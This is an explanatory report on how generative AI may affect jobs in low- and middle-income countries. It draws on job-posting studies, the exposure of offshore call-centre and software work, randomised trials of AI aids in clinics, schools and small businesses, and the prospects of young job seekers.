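About a fifth of jobs in these countries are exposed now. Under moderate progress, 22 per cent of the occupations not yet exposed would become exposed over ten years, but the share of exposed jobs would rise by only about 4 percentage points. The occupations next in the exposure ranking seem to employ few people in poorer countries, where many work in farming and other manual jobs near the bottom of the ranking.

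The advanced scenario assumes breakthroughs in "physical AI", meaning systems that control machines in the real world. Three-quarters of all occupations would then be exposed by 2035, including many in factories and on farms. The bank considers moderate progress the most likely, but the yearly percentages are assumptions chosen to show a range.

In separate scenarios for adoption, if AI spreads as the internet did, use in low- and middle-income countries could grow more than tenfold by 2035, but the gap with high-income countries would still widen from 24 to 46 percentage points of the population. If poorer countries close the gap by 2055, use could be almost 20 times today's level by 2035. The bank concludes that the speed of adoption will matter more than technical progress. Comparing how many times over adoption and exposure could grow overstates the importance of adoption, because adoption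 starts from a very low level, while exposure cannot exceed 100 per cent.

If AI could do manual work, farms and workshops would have a reason to adopt it that they lack today. But it would need a machine to act through, which would add the costs of credit, power and repairs that software mostly avoids. Low wages would therefore protect a farm labourer or a sewing-machine operator for longer than a clerk, even if AI became equally good at all three jobs.

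## Hiring since 2022 and the case of exported services

Exposure estimates and surveys of AI use don't show whether employers have changed whom they hire, so economists compare job postings from before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They find little change up to mid-2025 in low- and middle-income countries as a group. The clearest exception is work that companies in poorer countries sell to clients abroad, such as telephone support, bookkeeping and software.

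### Job postings in 84 countries

*Who Takes the Hit?* (2026), from the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), describes a study of 555 million online job postings from early 2021 to mid-2025. Lightcast collected the postings from 84 countries, half of them high-income. Jingyun Huang, Yan Liu, He Wang and Shu Yu wrote the study as a background paper for the World Bank's 2026 flagship report.

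The economists ranked occupations by how easily AI could substitute for the worker and split them at the median. They then compared how postings for the two halves changed after ChatGPT's release, using what economists call a difference-in-differences design. In its simplest form, the estimate is

effect = (ln V₁ − ln V₀) − (ln O₁ − ln O₀)

V is the number of postings for the occupations that AI can replace more easily, and O is the number for the others. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after ChatGPT's release, and small differences in natural logarithms (ln) are close to percentage changes. Using the first bracket alone would attribute to ChatGPT everything that happened to hiring in those years, including the end of the post-pandemic boom. Subtracting the second bracket removes whatever affected both groups of occupations equally.

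In high-income countries, postings for the more replaceable occupations fell by 5.8 per cent on average relative to the others, and the gap widened over time. In middle- and low-income countries the gap was much smaller and not statistically significant.

A relative fall of 5.8 per cent is consistent with several changes in the total number of vacancies. The numbers in the table are invented, and each half starts with 1,000 postings.

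| What happens to hiring | Replaceable occupations, after | Other occupations, after | Total, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole market shrinks | 848 | 900 | 1,748 |
| The whole market grows | 1,036 | 1,100 | 2,136 |
| Vacancies move from one half to the other | 970 | 1,030 | 2,000 |

In every row, the replaceable occupations end up 5.8 per cent behind the others. In the last row, total vacancies do not fall, because employers who advertise for fewer clerks advertise for more nurses or electricians. The estimate therefore measures a change in the kind of worker employers look for, and the number of jobs lost could be smaller or larger.

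The economists also held exposure to generative AI constant, to compare jobs like the clerk's with jobs like the judge's, which AI can affect to a similar degree but not replace equally easily. Liu, Wang and Yu did the same with American postings in *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*. The economists also adjusted for interest rates, because central banks were raising them sharply when ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates reduce hiring in some occupations more than in others.

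*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) raises the possibility that these jobs were already losing ground, in which case a before-and-after comparison would attribute part of an older decline to ChatGPT. An event study can help because it estimates the gap for each period separately. The gap points to AI if it stays flat until late 2022 and then opens up, but not if it was already widening. The economists ran such a study and found that the gap in high-income countries kept growing after ChatGPT's release. This fits a technology that spreads gradually, though a continuing older trend might look similar.

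The loss was also larger in richer countries and, among countries with similar income per person, in those with more use of generative AI, more schooling, better English or greater specialisation in digital services trade. These characteristics often go together, and 84 countries are too few to separate their effects with much confidence. The modest incomes of India and the Philippines should limit their losses, but both have many English speakers and sell a lot of office work abroad.

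### What job postings leave out

Most people in poorer countries find work without an online advertisement, for example through relatives or neighbours. The postings also come disproportionately from richer places. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that Lightcast collected more than 188 million postings in the United States alone between January 2021 and June 2025, equivalent to about a third of the total for the 84 countries. The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* reports that Lightcast collected 28 million in South Asia between 2020 and 2025, though the region has about five times the population of the United States.

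These omissions matter less for research on AI than they would for research on robots, because the missing workers mostly do jobs that generative AI can't yet do. Outsourcing companies, which hire many office staff, are also among the employers most likely to advertise online. Even so, the bank treats the finding for developing countries as tentative, and a few industries could have large losses even if the average effect is small.

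A fall in job postings also does not show how much employment has changed. Suppose a call centre has 1,000 agents and normally replaces the 300 who leave each year. If 300 leave and it fills only 240 vacancies, 20 per cent fewer than usual, it ends the year with 940 agents, a 6 per cent fall. But if it advertised less because only 240 agents left, its workforce has not shrunk. Call centres often have high staff turnover, so they can reduce their workforce considerably without dismissing anyone, and job seekers will notice first.

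Counts by occupation can also miss changes within a job. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* distinguishes shifts in hiring between occupations from changes employers make to job descriptions within the same occupation. If a firm still wants one bookkeeper, but now wants her to check software's entries and deal with clients, the counts would show no change.

### When the client is in another country

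A clinic in Cairo decides for itself whether to use software to answer its phone, and its receptionist's low wage is a good reason not to. A low wage protects a call-centre agent in Manila less, because her employer's client, perhaps a retailer in Ohio, also has a say in whether to automate her work.

The American retailer compares the price of AI with what the call centre charges, not with the worker's wage, and it can adopt AI as easily as any other American firm. Larger American firms use AI agents or process automation three times as often as similar firms in the developing countries the World Bank surveyed, so the call-centre worker in Manila is exposed to the American rate of adoption despite earning a Philippine wage.

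The retailer can replace her at least as easily as its own staff, because it owes her no redundancy pay and can order fewer hours or let the contract lapse. Her work also suits software unusually well. To send it abroad, the retailer had to write down its procedures, give outsiders access to customer records and agree on how to measure a good result, and a company needs all of these to set up an AI agent.

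Offshore agents' low prices still give them some protection from automation. At $0.15 a minute, AI saves the retailer $1.35 for each minute it takes over from an American agent who costs $1.50, but only $0.35 for each minute from an offshore agent who costs $0.50. A retailer with staff in both countries therefore gains more from automating at home. It might send more calls abroad if AI tools helped offshore agents handle questions that only American staff could answer before. The World Bank notes that better machine translation could open more services to foreign competition, which would help countries where few people speak the client's language well. It also expects AI to shift comparative advantage towards countries with plenty of capital, because AI takes a lot of capital to produce and saves labour.

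The effect on the exporting country depends largely on who automates the work. If a company in Bengaluru automates its own work and keeps the client, India loses some jobs but keeps the revenue, which the company can spend on new staff or services. If the client automates the work itself, India loses both the jobs and the revenue. Postings data can't distinguish the two cases because both appear only as fewer advertised vacancies.

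### Hiring in South Asia

The most detailed evidence on exported services is for South Asia and comes chiefly from the World Bank's *South Asia Development Update* (2025), which covers Lightcast job postings until early 2025. India accounts for the vast majority of these postings. The bank later extended the work to 196,202 firms. The table gives its main estimates, each measured relative to another group.

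| What the economists compared, before and after ChatGPT | Result for postings |
|---|---|
| Firms with more exposed jobs and firms with less exposed jobs | 1.6% fall |
| Office jobs that are highly exposed and easy to replace | about 20% fall |
| Call-centre agents and machine operators | 24% fall |
| Business services and other jobs | 35% slower growth |

The 1.6 per cent is the estimated effect of moving from a firm a quarter of the way up the exposure ranking to one three-quarters of the way up, not the fall in all South Asian hiring. It is much smaller than the 20 per cent partly because firms advertise many kinds of job. If easily replaced office posts made up 8 per cent of a firm's vacancies, a 20 per cent fall in those posts would reduce its total by 1.6 per cent. The bank estimates that such posts are about 7 per cent of all South Asian jobs, though their share of online postings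 is probably higher.

The bank's figures show that postings grew more slowly for some occupations than for others, not that vacancies fell. Postings for the most exposed and least protected occupations rose by 41 per cent on average, against 96 per cent for the least exposed ones. Some of that growth may reflect employers moving their advertising online.

Several features of the results suggest that AI played a part. The losses were concentrated in low-complementarity occupations such as software developers, call-centre agents, accountants and proofreaders. Postings for lawyers, teachers, architects and research managers, who are also highly exposed but whose responsibilities give them more protection, followed the same trend as those for less exposed jobs. Entry-level postings with the exposure of a software developer grew 21 per cent more slowly than those with the exposure of an electrician,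 while senior postings did not change. Researchers have found the same pattern in China and the United States.

The timing is less convincing, because postings for exposed jobs dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, and hardly any call centre could have rebuilt its operations around a chatbot within a few months. Western technology companies were also cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, and rising interest rates had made new projects more expensive. Either the cutbacks or the higher rates would have reduced orders for Indian software. The bank's method compares occupations and months, but unlike the 84-country study it does not adjust for sensitivity to interest rates. The most exposed occupations had also been growing more slowly before the release. The effect of AI in these occupations up to early 2025 is therefore probably smaller than 20 per cent, though a technology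 slump alone would not obviously have hit proofreaders and spared the protected jobs.

The World Bank divided employers into affiliates of multinationals based outside South Asia, South Asian suppliers with foreign customers, and local firms without foreign customers. Hiring slowed most in the affiliates and least in the local firms. The bank argues that multinationals can easily move an automated task to another country, while suppliers face some of the same pressure and local firms adopt AI more slowly. But the pattern would be the same if multinationals had cut hiring in every country in 2023, so it does not show that work has gone back to the United States or Europe.

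AI has created some vacancies too. By March 2025, the share of business services postings that listed AI skills had about doubled from its level before ChatGPT to 12 per cent, compared with 4 per cent elsewhere. Across South Asia, jobs that require AI skills pay 28 per cent more than similar jobs that don't. Most of these jobs are in India's southern technology cities and in Sri Lanka. An accountant who loses a back-office job in Kolkata is unlikely to get one soon, so the reinstatement effect may help India as a whole much more than it helps the people AI displaces.

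### Does cheaper service bring more work?

Outsourcing companies commonly argue that AI will make their services cheaper and that clients will then buy enough more to keep their staff busy. This is the productivity effect from the example of the hundred clerks, and the companies may be right. India provides the best test so far.

Its technology exports kept growing rapidly until at least mid-2025, even as hiring slowed. In the presentation *Jobs, AI, and Trade*, Ohnsorge (2026), the World Bank's chief economist for South Asia, describes rapid adoption of AI in outsourcing alongside a surge in exports and job losses among younger workers with upper-middling skills. The industry was right that clients would buy more, but they did not buy enough to keep hiring in line with other occupations. For example, if a company's exports rise by 20 per cent and its revenue per worker by 25 per cent, it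 needs 4 per cent fewer people.

Wage data support the same conclusion. Wages in South Asian business services fell by 8 per cent relative to other jobs after ChatGPT's release. If extra orders had fully replaced the work AI took over, employers would have had no reason to pay relatively less. Workers in the industry seem to have received a smaller share of its growing revenue, though the data do not show directly where the rest went.

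Growing exports also suggest that Indian companies did much of the early automating, since their sales would have suffered if clients had automated the work instead. This benefits India's balance of payments and the companies' owners. But many outsourcing contracts run for several years, so sales in 2025 partly reflect decisions that clients made before AI agents were useful to them. Hiring responds sooner than revenue, because a company that expects fewer orders stops recruiting before the orders fall.

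Call centres are a harder case than software. The Philippines has about 1.3 million call-centre workers, and their work depends on how many people telephone for help. Suppose a retailer's customers make 1,000 calls a day. American staff take the 400 difficult ones and a centre in Manila takes the 600 simple ones. If an AI agent resolves 70 per cent of the simple calls, Manila is left with 180. Sending Manila the difficult calls as well would bring it to 580, still fewer than before, and leave the American staff with no calls. For Manila to get 600 simple calls again, customers would have to make 2,000 of them, more than three times as many. But people ring a retailer about problems such as missing parcels, and cheaper support does not make those problems more common.

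Call volume needs to grow much less to preserve jobs when AI assists agents than when it handles calls alone. In a trial with customer-support staff, an AI assistant raised output by 15 per cent, so 15 per cent more calls would keep everyone employed. Some of that demand could come from small companies that could not previously afford telephone support. The industry's claim is plausible while AI mostly advises agents, but hard to believe for simple calls once AI resolves most of them unaided.

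Demand prospects are better for software, because many companies want programs they can't afford. The bank also thinks that India is moving from routine processing towards professional and analytical work, where AI may complement staff better. But software developers are among the least protected occupations in the bank's own ranking, so this shift does not guarantee that jobs are safe. The Philippines relies more on telephone work and has less professional and analytical work to move into.

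Neither industry employs a large part of its country's workforce. High-skill services, which include finance, information technology and professional work, account for no more than 3 per cent of jobs even in India and the Philippines, according to the World Bank's *Will Generative AI make good jobs harder to find?*. The share is between 13 and 20 per cent in high-income countries. In the Philippines, Mexico, Turkey and Vietnam, it had stopped rising before generative AI could have had much effect. Simulations by the bank's economists add to the worry about a white-collar bypass, because they suggest that the share may now peak earlier and at lower incomes. The economists call this "premature de-professionalization".

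Wider studies have reached different results on whether AI raises or lowers offshoring. In studies cited by the World Bank, Stapleton and O'Kane (2021) found more offshoring to developing countries, Bastos and Nayyar (2026) found no measurable effect, and Betai and Chen (2026) found less outsourcing through online platforms. The first study predates ChatGPT, so it covers earlier kinds of AI. The other two findings could both be right if clients first use AI to replace small, separate pieces of work and keep their large contracts for longer.

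### Freelance platforms

Online platforms let a client in one country hire someone in another for a single task, such as a translation, a logo or a short program. Many young South Asians with mid-level qualifications earn money this way, and the Lightcast postings do not cover this work. The platforms show most clearly how foreign clients choose between workers and chatbots, because each job is a new decision and the client can try a chatbot first at almost no cost.

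*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reviews several studies of freelance markets. Demirci and co-authors (2025) found that postings for automatable writing and coding jobs fell by 21 per cent compared with more manual jobs. Postings for image creation fell by 17 per cent. Teutloff and co-authors (2025) found that demand for work such as writing and translation fell most for short jobs. Results were mixed for work in which AI complements the freelancer.

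Short jobs may have suffered most because long projects often depend on knowing the client's business. A good reputation gave freelancers little protection, however. Hui and co-authors (2024) found that image generators reduced both the work and the earnings of freelance artists, including highly rated ones. In South Asia's outsourcing companies, by contrast, senior posts held up, perhaps because companies value experienced staff for supervising others and managing clients, which a freelancer who sells finished pictures doesn't do.

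Yiu and co-authors (2024) found that freelancers also adapted by bidding for fewer jobs and trying to set themselves apart from competitors, and that some left the platform. Programmers could use ChatGPT to take on kinds of programming they had not done before. This might help a freelancer in Dhaka, but it would also help her competitors in other countries.

These platforms make up a small part of world trade in services, and their clients were already comfortable buying work online. The platforms' losses are best read as an early sign of what clients do when nothing binds them to a supplier. Contracts, security checks and long relationships slow the same decision for clients of call centres and software companies.

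### AI agents since mid-2025

The 84-country data end in mid-2025, and the South Asian job postings end a few months earlier. Nearly all of this evidence therefore reflects chatbots that answered one question at a time and the first agents, which were unreliable.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that AI models can complete. It defines a task's length as the time skilled people take to finish it, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 this was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. On a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, public models now reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days.

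A client cannot replace its contractor with a system that fails half the time on such tasks. Someone has to notice and fix the failures, and the tasks in METR's tests have clearer instructions and are easier to check than most commercial projects. Still, while an hour of programming is a small part of an Indian software contract, many of the assignments that companies give junior engineers take about three days. Employers could not have responded to agents of this kind during the period the postings cover.

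Official assessments have become more cautious. The World Bank's *South Asia Economic Update* (2026), published in April, warns that job prospects are worsening in activities exposed to AI, and considers the possibility that AI or trade restrictions will slow the region's trade in services. The World Bank's *South Asia Economic Update, October 2026* (2026) reports that the region's firms still use AI less than those in advanced economies but are catching up. Their adoption of AI will matter more to workers who serve local customers than to those in Chennai or Cairo whose clients are abroad.

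## Trials of AI as an aid to less skilled workers

Workers who serve local customers may gain more from AI, because poor countries often lack the specialists whose knowledge it could supply. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 3.9, according to Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Many patients in Kenya instead see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult. If AI could give clinical officers some of a doctor's knowledge, it would assist them without taking anyone's job. Researchers have tested this idea in call centres, clinics, schools and small businesses.

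### Learning from the best call-centre agents

Experienced support agents know when to ask another question and how to calm an angry customer, but few could write down how they do it. A company can train a language model on records of their work. One AI supplier did this for a large American software firm, using GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The supplier trained it on past support chats labelled by outcomes, such as whether the agent had solved the problem, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. During each new chat, the tool shows suggested replies only to the agent, who decides whether to use them.

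*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 of the firm's agents as it introduced the tool, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The customers were small businesses in the United States, but 89 per cent of the agents worked in other countries, mainly the Philippines. The supplier could train only a few agents each week, so colleagues in the same team received the tool at different times. The study compared the change in output among agents who received the tool with the change among agents who did not yet have the tool.

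The tool raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15 per cent, from an average of about two. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30 per cent, while the best agents worked slightly faster but slightly less well. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no tool. Agents also seem to have learned from the tool, because when software faults cut off its suggestions they were still more productive than before they had it. Managers chose who received the tool first, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised trial, though a small randomised pilot gave similar results.

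In early 2024 the Chinese online retailer Alibaba gave an AI assistant to 2,895 agents, chosen at random from 5,940 with less than a year's experience. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents with the assistant identified the customer's problem 7.9 per cent faster than those without it and received slightly higher ratings. But just as many customers came back within three days with the same problem. The assistant could help an agent explain Alibaba's rules on refunds, but the agent still had to apply them.

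Ratings for the weakest fifth of agents rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, while those for the best fifth fell by about 0.3. When the best agents used the assistant, they spent more time on other customers' chats and replied more slowly. That may explain the fall in their ratings, though this explanation is less well supported than the fall itself.

### Clinics in Kenya and Nigeria

Medical advice is harder to judge than a support reply, because a support agent soon learns whether it has worked, while a clinician who sends a child home with the wrong medicine may never find out.

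Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic patient records. When a clinical officer completes a part of the record, an OpenAI model checks it using a prompt that includes local treatment guidelines. A green mark means no concern, a yellow one offers optional advice, and a red one opens a warning that the officer must read before continuing. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had led her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home, and that a specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

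The first large study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), covered 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors who read the notes found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. These clinicians also triggered fewer red warnings as the study went on, which suggests that they were learning. Their patients were not significantly more likely to say they felt better. Most of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

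Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. Some clinics had many more patients in one group than in the other. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the margin of error runs from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so the trial does not establish that patients benefited. Experts did rate the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes as better when clinicians had the tool.

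This may be partly because clinicians often ignored good advice. The experts judged 92 per cent of a sample of 1,000 red warnings to be at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20 per cent of these cases and partly in another 57 per cent.

Another possibility is that the notes improved more than the care did. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers with three years' training saw 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each, and revised it after feedback from an AI model. A doctor then examined and treated each patient and compared the original and revised plans. For the 491 patients in the main comparison, the doctor did not know which plan had been revised with AI.

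University doctors who only read the notes preferred the AI-assisted plans, but the doctors who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests showed no significant rise in the detection of malaria, urinary infections or anaemia. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms the doctor had recorded, its feedback improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors' plans.

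The model made nearly four recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third of them. The workers were only slightly better than chance at choosing the recommendations that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. They knew the doctor would treat the patient, so they may have weighed the advice less carefully than they would in ordinary practice.

Studies that rely on reviews of notes, such as that of Korom and colleagues, therefore probably overstate the benefit to patients. According to the World Bank, only 0.2 per cent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. The Penda trials used GPT-4o, which is now old. Newer models should give better advice, but clinicians still have to recognise good advice and act on it.

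### Schools and farm advice

Sierra Leone has too few qualified teachers, especially in rural areas. In 2025, Google and its partner Fab AI tested an AI tutor there in 48 mathematics classes with 1,763 pupils. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes how half the classes, chosen at random, used the tutor in half their lessons for eight weeks. The software mostly asks guiding questions and rarely gives the answer. Pupils shared devices in pairs, and the teacher introduced each topic and led a discussion afterwards.

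Test scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile, though the uncertainty range is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Google equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of normal progress in low- and middle-income countries, a large figure partly because pupils there learn little in a normal year. An outside organisation wrote the tests, but Google was evaluating its own product. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that the analysis covered only 1,423 of the pupils, about four-fifths.

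Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained the most. Google estimates that a pupil one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, while a pupil one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. Google suspects that weak reading, weak digital skills and low motivation held the others back.

Teachers remained essential in this trial. They designed the lessons and said the software had shown them new ways to teach familiar topics. The World Bank also relied on teachers when it tested ChatGPT as an English tutor in Edo State, Nigeria. A teacher opened each after-school session and guided pupils towards reasoning with the chatbot instead of asking it for answers. The bank's 2026 flagship report concludes that AI tutoring has produced meaningful improvements in several countries.

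The same report argues for using AI to advise farmers, but this differs from teaching a set curriculum. The best seed to plant depends on the soil, the rains and what the farmer can afford, and bad advice can cost a season's income. A trial in which Kenyan business owners, some of them in agriculture, asked AI for advice is a closer guide to what might happen.

### Why some Kenyan businesses lost money

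*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 640 small business owners in Kenya, which ran from May to November 2023. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask GPT-4 questions over WhatsApp. The researchers had instructed the model to act as a Kenyan business adviser. The other owners received an online training guide.

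On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. The published version of the study reports that owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10 per cent worse because of the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 per cent.

The researchers report in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) that owners in both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. The advice mixed standard suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, with ideas suited to the particular business. The weaker owners tended to act on the standard suggestions, while the stronger ones picked out ideas that fitted their business. For example, a cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

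Ordinary advice, such as cutting prices or advertising, can do harm. Suppose a kiosk buys a drink for 80 shillings and sells it for 100. If the owner cuts the price by 10 per cent, the profit on each drink falls from 20 shillings to 10, so the kiosk has to sell twice as many to earn the same. Few kiosks would attract that many new customers, and an owner who also pays for advertising loses even more.

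This explanation is less certain than the split. In their 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues suggested that weaker owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems.

Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, use the term "judgement burden" for the expertise people need to tell good AI output from bad before relying on it. The burden is light when the problem is narrow and the employer has already fitted the tool to it, as in the call centres, but heavy when an owner or health worker has to judge open-ended advice alone. Weaker workers have the least of this expertise.

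To test the idea, Dang and Nguyen studied a British university course in which a tutor checked AI-generated study materials before students received them. About three-quarters of the average gain came from the bottom fifth of students. The study compared only two year groups and cannot separate the effect of checking from that of having more material. Still, the idea fits the other trials better than the claim that AI always helps the least skilled most.

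Judgement alone does not explain the results, because weak pupils in Sierra Leone gained little even though teachers had prepared the lessons. Basic literacy may matter just as much in poor countries. The Filipino agents in the call-centre study already read and wrote English for a living.

### Does higher output per worker create jobs?

None of the trials shows whether employers then hired more staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or total employment. They point out that the software firm might hire more novices because they had become more productive, or might look for AI that replaces agents altogether.

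With a 15 per cent gain in productivity, 87 agents can do the work of 100. As with the hundred clerks, the number of jobs depends on demand. If wages make up half the price of support and the firm passes on the whole saving, the price falls by less than 7 per cent, and employment holds steady only if the price elasticity of demand is about 2. At Alibaba, by contrast, access to the assistant shortened a chat of almost eight minutes by about five seconds, which would hardly change how many agents the company needs.

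In Penda's clinics the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without the tool, so the tool did not free clinical officers to see more patients or give the company a reason to cut staff. The model cost $0.04 per patient, or less than $15,000 a year at 1,000 visits a day, excluding the cost of building the tool and training staff to use it.

Some economists expect AI to create many jobs in health and education because the need is so large. *AI-Led Growth and Jobs in the Emerging and Developing Economies*, an essay from the FII Institute, a Saudi foundation, cites a projected shortage of 6.1 million health workers in Africa by 2030 and argues that AI will enhance skilled jobs there. The essay offers a framework but no calibrated predictions. A shortage measured against need also differs from economic demand, which depends on the money available to hire. A ministry with money for 1,000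 nurses will hire 1,000, however many patients are waiting. The essay names public finance and training as the main limits on health jobs.

AI could ease the budget limit on hiring if it let a ministry employ two clinical officers for the price of one doctor. That would create jobs, but patients would be worse off unless the officers could do much of the doctor's work. The results from Kano suggest that AI advice does not yet bring health workers close to that standard.

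Evidence on business growth is also mixed. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) compares small areas of China that had a lot of AI activity before ChatGPT with areas that had less. The areas with more AI activity gained about 410,000 additional new firms over the following two years, or 6 per cent of all new firms in China. The whole increase came from small firms. Fewer large firms started up, perhaps because founders needed fewer staff, so more firms may not mean more jobs. The World Bank reports that employment in developing countries has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI, though these sectors might have grown without it.

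In Kenya, the stronger owners may have taken some of their extra sales from competitors. Such gains would raise some households' incomes without adding jobs in the town.

### A simulation in which cheaper AI does less harm

Cheaper AI can strengthen both the displacement effect and the productivity effect. Fofanah (2026) explores the balance between them in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, using a computer simulation with invented firms and workers. The results show how a mechanism might work, but Fofanah warns that they are not estimates for real markets.

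The simulated economy has 300 people looking for work and 25 firms with eight positions each. AI systems apply for the same jobs, and each firm hires the cheapest applicant who is good enough. Firms add positions when they expect the extra sales to cover the cost. Fofanah ran the simulation 30 times for each setting and compared the results with runs without AI, which ended with 250 positions in total.

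| Cost of an AI worker, as a share of the human wage | Positions in all firms | Rise in unemployment (percentage points) | Fall in the number of people employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 312 | 4.1 | 12 |
| 80% | 297 | 7.0 | 21 |
| 90% | 290 | 7.5 | 22 |
| 100% | 277 | 9.2 | 28 |

AI reduced human employment at every price, but by less when it was cheaper. When AI cost 70 per cent of the human wage, firms dismissed some people but opened many new positions, and people filled some of them. When it cost the full wage, firms dismissed nobody, but they grew little and AI systems took many of the new openings, a pattern that resembles so-so automation.

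Demand matters as much as price. With AI priced at 70 per cent of the wage, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points when the elasticity of demand was 1.5 and by almost nothing when it was 8. When Fofanah stopped firms from adding positions, unemployment rose by 23.7 percentage points.

Several assumptions limit how far these results apply. Wages are fixed, so people cannot keep a job by accepting less. An AI system that costs as much as a person still gets many jobs because it applies every period and never turns down an offer to wait for better pay, whereas under the wage rule a firm would gain nothing by switching. Every version also assumes an elasticity above one, which excludes services such as calls about missing parcels, where the losses would probably be largest.

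### Can poor countries choose technology that assists?

If the same technology can either replace or assist workers, governments might try to encourage uses that assist them. The World Bank's flagship report argues that most developing countries can benefit from AI without building the most advanced models. It recommends that they adopt existing tools, adapt them to local needs, and only later try to advance the technology. It describes "small AI", modest tools that suit local conditions, as especially promising. Adapting a model costs far less than building one, and it can correct mistakes caused by training data that comes mostly from a few languages and countries.

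Penda's tool, for example, uses a foreign company's model, but Penda, which is Kenyan, decided that the tool would check clinical officers' work and leave the decisions to them. Penda wrote a prompt with local guidelines and examples instead of training a model, and adjusted the warnings after clinicians complained of too many. An earlier version, which clinicians had to open themselves, was used in only about 60 per cent of visits, so Penda made the next one run automatically. The tool can also switch to another supplier's model.

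However, Penda had kept electronic records since 2017 and had its own technical and quality teams. A public clinic with paper files has no electronic record system to connect the tool to. The World Bank acknowledges that adapting AI takes skills, data and infrastructure that many countries lack. It also finds that the share of leading new models released openly has fallen since 2020. If that continues, companies in poor countries will depend more on the prices and terms of a few foreign suppliers.

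Sceptics also doubt that buyers can change the purpose of technology that others design. Like robot makers, AI developers earn most where labour is expensive, so they have strong reasons to build systems that need less of it.

A tool that a firm buys to assist its staff can later be used to replace them. At Alibaba, agents sent the assistant's suggestions unchanged about three times as often as they edited them first. A manager who sees that agents approve most messages of a certain kind may decide to have the software send those messages automatically.

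Governments have the most influence where they employ the workers. A ministry of health or education can buy tools that support clinical officers and teachers, and can test them before spending heavily. It can also pay for training that helps weaker staff judge AI advice. Governments have much less influence over private firms, though they can avoid taxing workers more heavily than software. The Philippine government has almost no say over whether an American retailer uses AI to help its Filipino call-centre agents or to replace them.

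## Young job seekers and informal work

An AI assistant for call-centre agents or clinical officers does not help people who have not found a job. Where the workforce is growing fast, employers can replace workers without dismissing anyone, by creating fewer jobs than they otherwise would. The loss falls on young people looking for their first job and does not show up in layoff figures.

### Jobs that never appear

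The table compares two invented countries with 1,000 clerks each. In both, software saves employers 20 posts in a year.

| | Young country | Ageing country |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks who retire | 20 | 40 |
| Extra clerks that growing firms need | 60 | 0 |
| Vacancies without the software | 80 | 40 |
| Vacancies with the software | 60 | 20 |
| Young people who want clerical work | 100 | 20 |
| Young people who miss out | 40, up from 20 | 0 |

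No clerk is dismissed in either country. In the ageing country, the software does work that employers could not have found people to do. In the young country, the number of clerks still rises from 1,000 to 1,040, so official statistics show the occupation growing even though twice as many young people miss out on clerical jobs.

About 1.2 billion young people will reach working age in developing countries between 2025 and 2035, according to the World Bank note *The Global Jobs Challenge* (Chrimes, Kose and Stamm, 2026).

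| Region | Young people reaching working age, 2025–2035 | Decade of the largest youth cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | just over 330 million | 2025–2035 |
| South Asia | about 280 million | 2011–2021 |
| East Asia and the Pacific | about 280 million | 1978–1988 |
| Middle East and North Africa, with Afghanistan and Pakistan | 170 million | 2025–2035 |
| Latin America, and Europe and Central Asia | 165 million together | 2006–2016 and 1994–2004 |

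The World Bank's *The Surest Path out of Poverty* projects that these economies will generate about 420 million jobs over the next decade, or 35 for every 100 young people, leaving about 780 million more young people than jobs. GovInsider's *Job creation should be a priority for all, says World Bank* (2026) gives a range of 400 to 600 million jobs over 15 years, enough for between a third and half of young people.

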